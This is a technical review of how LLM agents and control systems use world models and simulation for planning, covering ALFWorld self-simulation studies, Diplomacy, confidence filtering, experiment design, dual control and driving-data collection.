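*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) reports that WebDreamer raised the success rate of a GPT-4o agent on a web benchmark from 26% to 37%. It also describes a puzzling result from the WMA study, in which an agent with a prompted world model could do worse than one that planned without simulation, although the same agent chose far better when it saw the true result of each action.

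Both loops usually look one step ahead, because the number of predictions grows quickly with each further step. With four possible actions at every step, looking one step ahead takes four predictions and looking three steps ahead takes 84. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) therefore varies how far ahead the agent looks. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* also describes agents that use the world model only to check an action they have already chosen, which takes less computation. Agents in the simulated shop did this when they predicted the result of each purchase before making it.

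### 1,590 household decisions

WebDreamer's loop gives an agent's scorer a predicted result, but also more text about each action. Chen and Chen separated these two effects by keeping the planner fixed and changing only the text beside each action.

Chen and Chen collected 1,590 decisions from 267 games of ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Each decision had four candidate actions, one of which was impossible at that moment. A planning program with full knowledge of the game calculated how many steps would remain after each candidate, so they could grade every choice exactly. A random choice would be a best action about 26% of the time. The table shows how often each model chose a best action.

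| Text beside each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Neutral text of the same length | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| The purpose of the action | 69.6% | 86.4% | 87.0% |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| The model's prediction for another action | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| The true result with success and failure swapped | 57.9% | 77.8% | 75.5% |
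| The true result without newly revealed objects | 74.8% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| The true result | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

True results raised accuracy by 8.1 to 11.0 percentage points, while the models' own predictions changed it by at most 1.2. False results lowered accuracy considerably, so the scorers were not ignoring the text. The neutral text shows that length alone made little difference. Describing an action's purpose raised accuracy by at most 1.9 points.

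### Whether an action is possible

*Executability* means whether an agent can carry out an action at all in the current state. If it can't, ALFWorld responds "Nothing happens."

In one decision, the agent was already at a garbage can, where it had just seen the CD it needed. Without predictions, Llama gave its highest rating, 7.34 out of 9, to taking the CD. It then predicted that if it went to the garbage can, it would arrive and see the CD. This prediction raised the useless move's rating from 6.82 to 7.47, and Llama chose it. When the true result replaced the prediction, the rating fell to 5.04.

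Llama predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions, compared with 25% for Qwen and 27% for Gemma. The larger models gained little from their better predictions because they already avoided most impossible actions, choosing one in fewer than 4% of decisions. Their predictions also tended to be more accurate when they had already ranked the impossible action last and so needed the prediction least. Qwen predicted the failure in 84% of those decisions, but in only 62% of the others.

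Predictions helped when they came from a better-informed model. Llama's accuracy rose by 5.0 points when it used Qwen's predictions, but Qwen's accuracy fell by 3.3 points when it used Llama's. Correcting only the errors about whether an action was possible raised all three models' accuracy, by 2.1 to 5.2 points. Asking each model to check an action's preconditions before predicting was less effective. The models then mistook far fewer impossible actions for possible ones, but Llama also began to reject a quarter of the possible ones. Only Qwen's accuracy rose, by 1.3 points.

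Much of the remaining benefit of true results came from learning what was in unexplored places. In the 572 decisions where the best action was to look somewhere new, true results raised accuracy by 18 to 21 points. The models' own predictions changed accuracy by −3.0 to 2.1 points, since a model cannot deduce where a particular mug is in the game.

These figures partly reflect the test's design, which included exactly one impossible action in every decision. An agent that proposes fewer impossible actions would benefit less from knowing which ones they are.

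### Why wrong predictions helped over whole games

Chen and Chen then had the two larger models play 134 new games of up to 40 steps, proposing their own actions.

| Method | Games solved, Qwen | Average steps, Qwen | Games solved, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first choice, without rating | 74.6% | 17.4 | 77.6% |
| Rate the actions alone | 81.3% | 17.3 | 70.9% |
| Add the purpose of each action | 86.6% | 15.8 | 73.9% |
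| Add what the agent last saw at each destination | 87.3% | 14.7 | 72.4% |
| Add the model's own predictions | 90.3% | 13.7 | 76.9% |
| Add predictions for other actions | 76.1% | 20.8 | Not tested |
| Add true results | 88.8% | 12.7 | 77.6% |

Qwen's own predictions helped as much as true results did, even though they were often wrong. When Qwen followed a prediction that an unvisited place held the object it needed, it found the object there only 32% of the time. Without predictions, it found the object on 16% of first visits to a place, so the predictions did contain useful guesses.

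The predictions also reminded the agent of what it had seen. In one game, Qwen had to put a watch in a safe. Without predictions, it searched 12 shelves in order, then searched the same shelves again and ran out of steps. With predictions, it finished in 16 steps. Chen and Chen conclude that self-simulation mainly restates information the model already has at the point where it chooses an action. The history grows long over a game, and when the scorer is given only an action such as "go to shelf 3", it has to find the relevant part of that history itself.

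The recalled observations support this explanation. They contain no predictions, yet they accounted for 8 of the 12 additional games that Qwen solved with its own predictions. The other four games are too few to show whether the predictions contributed anything else.

The evidence from Gemma is weaker. Gemma solved only two more games with recalled observations than by rating the actions alone, a difference that could easily be chance. It had done worse when rating the actions than when taking its first choice, and its predictions recovered most, but not all, of that loss. Both experiments used a single deterministic game and looked one step ahead, so a web agent or a specially trained world model might behave differently.

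### More candidates in Diplomacy

In ALFWorld, nothing changes unless the agent acts, but in Diplomacy the result of an order also depends on the other players' simultaneous orders, which the agent cannot see. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* tested whether language models trained on human games could help an agent play Diplomacy. The agent sampled up to ten sets of orders, had the model predict the board after each, and chose the set with the best predicted board. It played against six copies of a program trained to imitate human players.

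When the model received the other players' orders, the agent won more territory with more candidates. With ten candidates, a small model trained on 320,000 transitions helped the agent almost as much as the game's own rules did. But when the same model received only the agent's orders, the predicted gain kept growing with more candidates while the real gain stayed close to zero.

Choosing the highest of many uncertain predictions would produce some of this gap by itself. The model also has to predict the opponents' orders, and its predictions may differ for each candidate set of orders. A candidate can then score highest because the model happened to pair it with weaker opposition. The study measured this by changing the agent's orders in ways that left the next board the same. Two fine-tuned models still predicted a different board in 52% and 60% of these cases, compared with 33% and 29%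 when they received the opponents' orders.

Increasing the model's size barely improved its predictions when it was given only the agent's orders. A model with 8 billion parameters predicted the whole next board correctly 20.8% of the time, compared with 20.1% for one with 1.7 billion. The study recommends planning for a range of orders opponents might give instead of a single guess.

### A perfect simulator that agents used badly

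In the main experiment of *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models that accept images an exact copy of the environment. An agent could try an action in the copy and see its true result before deciding what to do in the real environment, so wrong predictions did not cause the agents' failures. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake, moving through a house, handling objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban puzzles.

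| Model | Attempts in which it used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Over 99% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

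Success fell for six of the nine models. The usage rates imply about 680 attempts per model in each condition, so a change of less than about five points in any one model could be due to chance. Average success rose only for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which suggests that newer models may use a simulator better.

Agents used the simulator even less for questions about images, where a video generator supplied the predictions. GPT-5 never used it, and GPT-4o used it for 0.2% of the questions. Access to the simulator changed each model's average accuracy by at most one point.

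Requiring the agents to simulate every action lowered the average success rate in all four interactive tasks. Agents often repeated actions or kept making new plans without carrying them out. They also tended to use the simulator to confirm one guess instead of comparing several. Attempts with more simulator calls failed more often, although this may be because agents called the simulator more on hard tasks.

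Chen and Chen's scorers did benefit from true results, even though they were smaller models. Their fixed loop obtained a result for every candidate before the model chose, so the model never had to decide when to simulate, what to try or when to stop. The tasks also differed, but Qian and colleagues likewise attribute the poor performance mainly to these decisions.

### Confidence and its checks

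An agent could avoid some of these errors by recognizing doubtful predictions, but it first has to distinguish confidence in a prediction from confidence in the task. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the agent gives a number from 0 to 100 with each action, meant to estimate the probability that the whole task will succeed given what has happened so far. The paper uses this rather than the probability that the current step is correct because a long task usually has many valid routes. The estimate may help an agent decide when to ask for help, but it does not indicate whether a particular prediction is reliable, since an agent can predict the next page perfectly and still have no way to finish the task.

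Researchers have tested two signals of confidence in predictions against real outcomes. Both use the probabilities that a language model assigns to its own output.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, used the average probability of all the words in a prediction. For a prediction of n tokens (words or parts of words) with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the confidence is

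q = exp[(1/n) Σ log pᵢ].

WorldEvolver shows the agent a prediction only if the prediction's confidence score reaches a threshold. It also stores real transitions and writes rules based on its mistakes. In ALFWorld and the science game SciWorld, predictions with higher confidence usually matched the real text more often.

However, the average can hide uncertainty about one crucial token. If the model gives 29 tokens of a 30-token prediction a probability of 100% and the other a probability of 50%, q is still 0.977. That one token might determine whether a door is predicted to be open or closed. The thresholds were therefore very close to 1, such as 0.99999.

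Even so, the filter seems to have hidden few predictions. In ALFWorld, one agent saw a prediction on 17,867 of at most 20,100 steps (134 tasks, with five attempts each and up to 30 steps per attempt). In a separate test, only 53% of the same model's predictions for ALFWorld matched the real text exactly. Some mismatches were probably harmless differences in wording, but the agent may still have seen many wrong predictions.

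The improvement in planning was small. Across two language models, two kinds of agent and both games, agents solved 409 of 896 tasks with the filtered predictions and 391 without a world model, and the confidence intervals overlapped in every combination. Better predictions did not necessarily lead to better plans. Clearing the stored memories before each recorded trajectory cut exact matches in SciWorld from 52% to 21%. When Zhang and colleagues cleared them before each planning task, success fell by only about one point, though the agent could still learn during its five attempts.

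### Running the doubtful cases for real

*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the other signal on agents that write machine-learning programs. Running such a program can take hours, so a prediction saves much more time than it does in a text game. The world model reads the program and a description of the data, then predicts the program's output, including any error message and the program's score.

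The first token of the prediction gives the type of error, or "no error" if there is none. The confidence is the probability of the most likely type. On 1,700 programs that had also been run, 77.9% of the predicted outputs were correct, and accuracy rose steadily with confidence.

If this confidence is below a threshold, the agent runs the program it has chosen. Otherwise, it continues with the predicted output. Regardless of confidence, it runs any program whose predicted score would be the best so far and skips any program it expects to exceed the time limit. Predictions of a new best score are the most likely to be too high.

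Ko and colleagues tried this rule with five ways of choosing programs, on 17 machine-learning competitions. It reduced real running time by 30% to 40%. The agents' average leaderboard position rose for four methods and fell slightly for the fifth, but most of these changes were within the margin of error. In a separate test with one of the methods, the rule reached a similar final result in 19% less running time than skipping runs at random, so using the confidence score helped beyond just running fewer programs.

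One of the five methods adds a bonus for uncertainty, so the agent favours programs whose predictions are uncertain. This is the opposite of pessimism, and it makes sense when a failed run only wastes time. In one comparison, the bonus raised the average leaderboard percentile from 38.6 to 45.4.

The confidence check tested new programs for the same 17 competitions the world model had seen in training, which included about 497,000 earlier programs. On three competitions missing from its training data, only 53.3% of its outputs were correct. If confidence does not fall along with accuracy on such competitions, the agent will skip the runs it most needs.

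### Uncertainty about the present

A prediction can also be unreliable because the agent does not know the current state. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car about to change lanes. A simulator may show the lane as clear even though nobody has checked the blind spot. Sampling many futures might reveal the danger, but it would mix uncertainty about the blind spot with randomness in what happens next.

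Their agents can instead ask about the current state. In ALFWorld, for example, an agent can ask where an egg might be and receive a list of places with probabilities. If four places are equally likely and the agent finds no egg in the fridge, the probability for each of the other three rises from 25% to 33%. The agent can then look in the most likely place before it plans further.

Kumar and colleagues tested three language models in three games. Agents did better when they could both ask questions and check whether an action was valid. In two of the games, a full list of possibilities also helped more than a memory of past observations alone.

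That comparison does not isolate the value of representing uncertainty, because the researchers had built the games' rules into the list. In one task, the egg was in a garbage can, and an agent without the list ran out of steps searching shelves and drawers where the game never puts eggs. The list excluded those places from the start, which a memory of past observations could not have done.

In another test, Kumar and colleagues made some hiding places much more likely than others, then showed agents either the possible places alone or the places with their probabilities. Both groups had similar final success rates, but the agents that saw the probabilities finished sooner. In all these tests the beliefs were accurate by design, but a learned model would have to estimate them from its own data.

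## Choosing which new data to collect

When a planner's model is unreliable somewhere important, new data can help, but the choice of data often matters more than the amount. For the two-wheeled robot recorded only while driving almost straight, predictions about turning on the spot had a variance of 4.01, in units of the noise variance. If the variance at some input is v, one new trial at that input reduces it to

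v/(1 + v).

One turn on the spot therefore reduces the variance for that motion to 4.01/5.01, or 0.80, and the variance for pivoting on a stopped wheel from 1.01 to 0.20. Recordings of nearly straight driving reduce the variance only in inverse proportion to their total number, so the engineer would need about 400 more of them to reach 0.80 for turning on the spot.

More of the old kind of data helps so little because it increases both eigenvalues of the Gram matrix by the same factor, leaving the larger about 400 times the smaller. Adding a single turn on the spot raises the smaller eigenvalue from 0.5 to 2.5.

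### What an experiment should reduce

The best trial depends on its purpose. If the robot will only ever drive straight ahead, one more straight run reduces the relevant variance five times as much as a turn on the spot does. *Experiment design*, the branch of statistics that deals with such choices, offers several criteria. A widely used one is to maximize the determinant of the Gram matrix V, which minimizes the volume of the confidence ellipsoid around the estimates. An engineer can also minimize:

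- the overall error, which is the sum of the coefficients' variances and is proportional to the trace of V⁻¹ (the sum of its diagonal entries)
- the error in the worst direction, which is proportional to 1/λ_min(V)
- the error that matters for the task, which is proportional to the trace of HV⁻¹, where H measures how much errors in the coefficients cost.

H contains the second derivatives of the planner's loss with respect to the coefficients, taken at zero error. If the planner acts as though its estimates were correct, its loss is zero when they are. Zero is the minimum, so the slope there is also zero, and a small error e in the coefficients produces a loss of about ½eᵀHe.

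Suppose an engineer has 1,000 trials to divide between two coefficients. A trial on the first is 100 times as informative as a trial on the second, but a squared error in the first is 10,000 times as harmful as an equal squared error in the second.

| What the engineer minimizes | Trials on the first coefficient | Larger of the two variances | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error | 91 | 0.0011 | 1.10 |
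| Worst direction | 10 | 0.0010 | 10.0 |
| Task loss | 909 | 0.011 | 0.12 |

The worst-direction criterion neglects the first coefficient because it is easy to measure, even though small errors in it are expensive.

Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems*, prove that this conflict occurs in linear quadratic regulation. In one example, disturbances to one state variable shrink by a factor ρ per step. When ρ is close to 1, this variable is easy to excite, so the overall-error and worst-direction criteria put most of the input's energy into the other variables. But errors about this variable cause most of the loss, and the task criterion's advantage grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. In another example, with n state variables, the same two criteria lead to about n times as much loss as the task criterion, and even the best Gaussian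 noise leads to about n² times as much.

The best experiment depends on the unknown system, so their algorithm works in rounds. It starts with random inputs, fits a model, designs the next inputs as if that model were correct, and repeats with a longer round. For stable linear systems and long enough experiments, the final loss falls as 1/T, where T is the length of the experiment, and no method can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors. They also prove that after sufficiently rich exploration, planning as if the fitted model were correct is close to the best use of the data.

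Carefully designing input signals is not always worth the effort. In *High Effort, Low Gain*, Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli (2025) study how to identify which of several known candidate systems is the real one. In one example with a single input, random noise is as informative as the best possible signal of the same power. But if the system has nine more inputs unrelated to the uncertain part, random noise wastes 90% of its power on them.

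In nonlinear systems, random inputs may never reach the states that matter for the task. *Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems* (Wagenmaker, Shi and Jamieson, 2023) gives an example with ten narrow regions, each of which adds its own unknown force. The goal lies inside one region, so a good controller needs to know only that region's force. Random inputs almost never reached the goal region. A method that tried to learn all the coefficients equally well could plan its way there, but it spent much of its time on the nine irrelevant regions. Only exploration aimed at the task found a near-optimal controller. This task-directed method estimates only the coefficients of the nonlinear functions, so the engineer must know the functions themselves in advance.

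When the task is not yet known, *Information-theoretic receding-horizon active learning of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2026) aims for good predictions throughout a chosen region of states and inputs. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) considers a machine whose dynamics have changed and that can run a few trials before its next task is known. The method rates each trial by its usefulness across a range of possible tasks.

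There is much less guidance for neural networks. The review *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) notes that researchers have paid little attention to input design for learned models, although these models often need the most data. In *Online design of experiments by active learning for nonlinear system identification*, Xie and Bemporad (2025) chose inputs while the system was running and needed fewer samples than with random inputs on several nonlinear benchmarks.

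### Dual control

Only the final controller's performance matters in these designs, so the machine can perform poorly during the experiment. A machine in regular use, however, usually has to perform well while it learns. Around 1960, the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum formulated this problem as *dual control*, in which the controller chooses actions both for their results and for the information they provide.

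Suppose a cart stands one unit from a mark, and a command u moves it from x to x + bu. The motor may be wired backwards, so b is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The controller tries to minimize the squared distance from the mark, summed over ten steps. After a command u, the expected squared distance on the first step is 1 + u². A controller that considers only the next step therefore does nothing, and its total is 10. A dual controller gives a small test push of 0.1. This raises the expected squared distance on the first step to 1.01 but reveals b, so the next command can move the cart exactly to the mark, and the expected total is 1.01. If noise also moved the cart, the test push would have to be stronger.

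To solve such a problem exactly, the controller has to plan how its beliefs will change as well as how the cart will move. The belief here is a single probability, but for a linear system with eight state variables and two inputs, it consists of 80 estimated coefficients and the 55 distinct entries of the Gram matrix. A table with ten values for each of these 135 numbers and each of the eight state variables would have 10¹⁴³ entries. According to *Reinforcement Twinning with Twin-Guided Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026), exact dual control is practical only for relatively small problems.

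A few special cases have explicit solutions. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives one for a linear system whose dynamics are known except for the effect of its single input. The controller adds randomness to its commands until it has enough data, then acts as if its estimate of that effect were correct.

Most practical methods for choosing new data are approximate. *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) considers a machine that has to find its own best operating point. The expected squared distance between the machine's output and that point equals the squared distance to the current estimate of the point plus the uncertainty of the estimate. The controller minimizes the predicted sum, so it explores only as far as the predicted drop in uncertainty outweighs the added squared distance from the estimate. *Trajectory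 Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) instead makes exploration a separate decision with its own budget.

Performing well during learning slows the improvement of the final controller. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson prove that if a controller loses as little as possible over T steps of learning, the final controller's loss falls only as 1/√T, compared with 1/T after free exploration. Ignoring constants, that is 0.01 rather than 0.0001 after 10,000 steps. According to *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026), this happens because a nearly optimal controller does not produce enough information to identify the system.

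### Retraining on the planner's own behaviour

A simpler approach is to let the planner act and learn from what happens. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture established this approach in the early 1990s. The agent acts, updates its model with the results, and uses simulated steps from the model to improve its policy before it acts again.

Ross and Bagnell proved what such a loop can guarantee. In each round, half of the new data come from the planner's current policy and half from a fixed source of exploration, such as an expert. The engineer refits the model to all the data so far, and the planner computes a new policy. The regret of the best policy found, relative to any other policy π′, is then at most

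C_π′ × γ/(1 − γ)² × (average L1 error on the data from all rounds),

if the planner solves each planning problem exactly. C_π′ is the concentrability coefficient of π′ relative to the exploration data. Unlike the bound for a single log, this one doesn't contain the planner's own coefficient. Half of each round's data come from the planner's policy, so no state-action pair can be more than twice as common in its behaviour as in those data.

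For example, let γ be 0.9, the average error 0.001, the comparison policy's coefficient 2 and the planner's coefficient 1,000. The bound for a single log is 45, which is useless because no policy can earn more than 10. The bound for the loop is 0.18. But the loop's average error includes the places the planner visited, so the guarantee is weak if no model in the class can fit both those places and the exploration data.

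Ross and Bagnell tested the loop on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. The helicopter learned to hover and to circle with its nose pointing inwards with each of the three exploration sources they used. In each hovering test, training on the exploration data alone worked well with only one of the three. An earlier method that used the expert only in the first round stopped improving too soon. They attribute this to the lack of later demonstrations, because the planner's own data keeps growing and can outweigh a small fixed set from the expert.

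The guarantee also doesn't mean that every round will be better than the last. In the ten-hero game, retraining on the policy's latest games made the model more accurate, but the policy still collapsed repeatedly.

### Seeking disagreement

The planner can also look for places where its model is uncertain. Plan2Explore, which Ramanan Sekar and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains an ensemble to predict the features of the next observation and rewards an exploration policy for reaching states where the predictions disagree. Rewarding disagreement instead of prediction error keeps the agent from being drawn to random outcomes. The policy trains inside the world model, so it can seek out states it expects to be informative before it has visited them. After exploring without a task, the agent can use the same model to learn tasks.

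Rewarding an agent for finding data on which models disagree reverses the penalty in methods such as MOPO. A system can do both, as Liu and colleagues' does, by rewarding disagreement when the agent explores the real environment and penalizing it when the policy trains inside the model.

However, an agent that seeks disagreement among its networks will overlook errors they all share, such as those on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor. It may also use trials to reduce uncertainty that doesn't affect the task, as the method that explored all ten regions did. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, seeking uncertainty was no better than gathering more data of the kind already collected.

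### Staging failures for an expert to annotate

In driving, the most informative trials are often crashes. Logs of competent driving contain few of them, and an agent that explores by itself has to cause them. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, let other drivers fail in the simulator CARLA instead. Their 22 million steps, about 613 hours of driving, come from three sources:

1. An expert drove 10 million steps and had 1,669 collisions.
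2. Thirteen partly trained drivers, with random errors added to their actions, drove another 10 million steps and had 28,629 collisions.
3. The expert drove 2 million steps with random errors and scripted mistakes, such as braking late for a hazard.

The script delayed braking only when the expert could still have stopped afterwards. These mistakes give the model examples of both braking and not braking for similar hazards. When the expert wanted to brake for a hazard, collisions in the next 1.6 seconds were about half as common if the car braked as if it didn't.

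At every state, the expert also recorded what it would have done and how good the situation was for a competent driver. The world model learns what happens after a mistake, and a policy learns how to recover from it. The expert is a trained program, so it can label millions of states it would never have reached.

Qu and colleagues then let the planner drive for another million steps and updated the model on the results. Finally, they looked for gaps in the data and found that only 14% of the collisions they analysed involved pedestrians. They added 6.5 million steps, including many in which pedestrians step into the road, and retrained the system. They tested each version three times on each of 76 routes. The driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced for each collision or traffic violation.

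| Version | Driving score | Vehicle collisions per 100 km | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the expert's labels, no planning | 0.65 | 27.9 | 19.5 |
| Planning with the world model | 0.62 | 31.7 | 20.6 |
| With a penalty for predicted collisions | 0.70 | 28.3 | 12.7 |
| Dynamics updated on the planner's driving | 0.72 | 22.7 | 14.7 |
| Predicted rewards and collision risks updated too | 0.77 | 20.6 | 8.8 |
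| Retrained with the added data | 0.80 | 16.0 | 5.5 |

The full update raised the score by 0.07 over the planner with only the collision penalty (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.12). The score rose in towns where the planner had driven during the update, but not in two where it hadn't. The last increase could be due to chance (−0.01 to 0.08), partly because the retrained car was more cautious and got stuck more often.

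All these versions learned from staged failures, so the comparison does not show how much the failures contributed. DreamerV3, a standard world-model agent, scored 0.82 after training on the same recordings without the expert's labels, and it hit fewer pedestrians. The difference in score is not significant, but it suggests the recordings may matter more than the particular planner.

The planner avoids plans that its model rates as dangerous, so the remaining crashes are mostly those the model fails to predict. On recorded collisions from the training data, the offline model gave a crash a probability above 50% one second beforehand in at least 95% of cases. The final system had 68 collisions while moving during its test drives, and its model gave such a warning about the planner's own plan in only about 4% of them.

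### When trials are dangerous or impossible

If a real machine has to explore, a safe controller can limit the risk while a small random signal provides information. With this use in mind, Li and colleagues proved that such a signal is enough to identify a linear system under a nonlinear policy. One kind of safe controller lets the machine explore freely in the middle of the safe region and takes over near the edge.

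A simulator can show the consequences of a crash without causing one, and it can help choose real trials. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* describes ASID, a method that uses a simulator to design real movements that reveal physical properties. But a simulator adds false information where its rules are wrong. In a second simulator that Qu and colleagues used, the other cars replay recorded routes and do not react, so a car that slows down may be hit from behind. A planner trained there could learn that braking is dangerous. During the online updates, Qu and colleagues therefore switched off a rule that kept the predicted risk from rising with harder braking.

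Expert demonstrations cover the states that a good policy visits, which keeps the comparison policy's coefficient small in Ross and Bagnell's bound. However, they rarely include recoveries from mistakes. An expert can supply some of this missing data by labeling other drivers' mistakes. Outside simulation, Qu and colleagues suggest doing this on a test track with a safety driver.

### Why a model's own rollouts are not evidence

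Filling a gap in the log with the model's own predictions lowers the calculated error without making the model more accurate. Suppose the engineer uses the fitted model to generate 100 predictions about turning on the spot and adds them to the log as if the robot had made those turns. Least squares returns exactly the same coefficients, because they already fit the new entries perfectly. But the Gram matrix now includes the 100 turns, so the calculated standard error falls from 2.00σ to 0.10σ, as it would after 100 real turns, while the typical real error stays at 2.00σ.

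The same holds for any model. Once the log is fixed, the model's rollouts depend only on its fitted parameters and random numbers. The rollouts would be equally likely whichever environment had produced the log, so they provide no further evidence about which one did.

Rollouts can still help a planner make better use of what the model has learned. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) used imagined rollouts to train a network that improves plans. The network matched or beat existing planners on three simulated tasks with nine rollouts per decision, whereas the strongest competing method needed 9,000. The world model did not change during this training, so its predictions were no more accurate afterwards.
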